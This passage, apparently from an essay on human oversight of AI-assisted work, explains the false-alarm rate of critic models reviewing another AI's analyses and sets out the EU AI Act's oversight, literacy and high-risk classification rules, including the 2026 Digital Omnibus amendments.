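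A critic also raises false alarms, which matter more as the first AI improves. Suppose it flags 60% of faulty analyses and 10% of sound ones. Of 300 analyses with a 4% error rate, 12 are faulty and 288 are sound, so the critic flags about 7 faulty ones and 29 sound ones. Only one flag in five is correct. If the error rate drops to 1%, about one flag in 17 is correct.

When a second AI model reviews the first one's work, an analyst can dismiss most of its false alarms in a minute or two. A marketer doing the analyst's job may not be able to tell a sound objection from a foolish one, and will probably start ignoring the objections after a dozen false alarms. Second models therefore seem most useful for deciding which work a specialist should see, or for suggesting tests with a clear result. They are less useful if they miss the same errors as the first model, which may often happen when the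 models' criticisms overlap.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for systems that it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's online edition of *Article 14* requires companies that build these systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who do this must be able to:

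- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override its output;
- stop it safely.

When a system identifies someone remotely, for example by their face, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum authorities can be exempt.

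Article 14 is stronger on authority than on skill. A person who can override the system may still not know when to, and the failed warnings suggest that awareness of automation bias does not prevent it. *Article 26* in the same edition partly addresses this by requiring organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This comes closer to matching review to knowledge distance, although the article sets no test of competence.

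These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment passed in July, postponed the rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products that need outside safety certification. Machinery no longer falls directly under these rules. Instead, the Commission must write matching requirements into the EU's machinery regulation, to apply by the same date.

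The amendment also weakened the Act's AI literacy duty. Article 4 used to require organisations to ensure that staff who work with AI were sufficiently AI-literate. Organisations now have to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Lawmakers argued that a strict duty did not suit every organisation and especially burdened smaller companies.

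This change affects cross-role work more than the delay does, because Article 4 isn't limited to high-risk systems. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act's definition of a deployer, which covers any organisation using AI under its authority. The online shop must therefore still do something about its marketers' AI literacy. A general course on how language models work might satisfy the law, but probably wouldn't help anyone notice a skewed comparison.

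Article 14 mostly doesn't reach ordinary office work, because the Act classifies systems by what they are for. Apart from AI in regulated products, a system is high-risk only if its intended purpose falls within a listed use. National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission's Draft Guidelines* gives the eight areas:

- recognising people by their faces or other physical features
- running vital infrastructure
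- schooling and job training
- hiring and managing workers
- access to important services, whether public or private
- policing
- immigration and asylum
- courts and elections

The list does not include analysing a discount email or building an address page, no matter how serious a mistake might be or how little the worker knows about the task. Even within the listed areas, the Act can exempt systems that only do preparatory work, such as sorting documents. ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission's new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* notes that this exemption does not cover profiling, which means automatically assessing people from their personal data.

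Under the European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a general-purpose tool can count as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. Some general chatbots could therefore fall under the high-risk rules unless their providers clearly limit how they can be used.

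An employer can also make a tool subject to the rules by changing its purpose. If a human resources manager sets up a general chatbot to rank job applicants, the company may take on the legal duties of the system's provider, including those in Article 14. The system would still count as high-risk even if a person made the final choice, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*.
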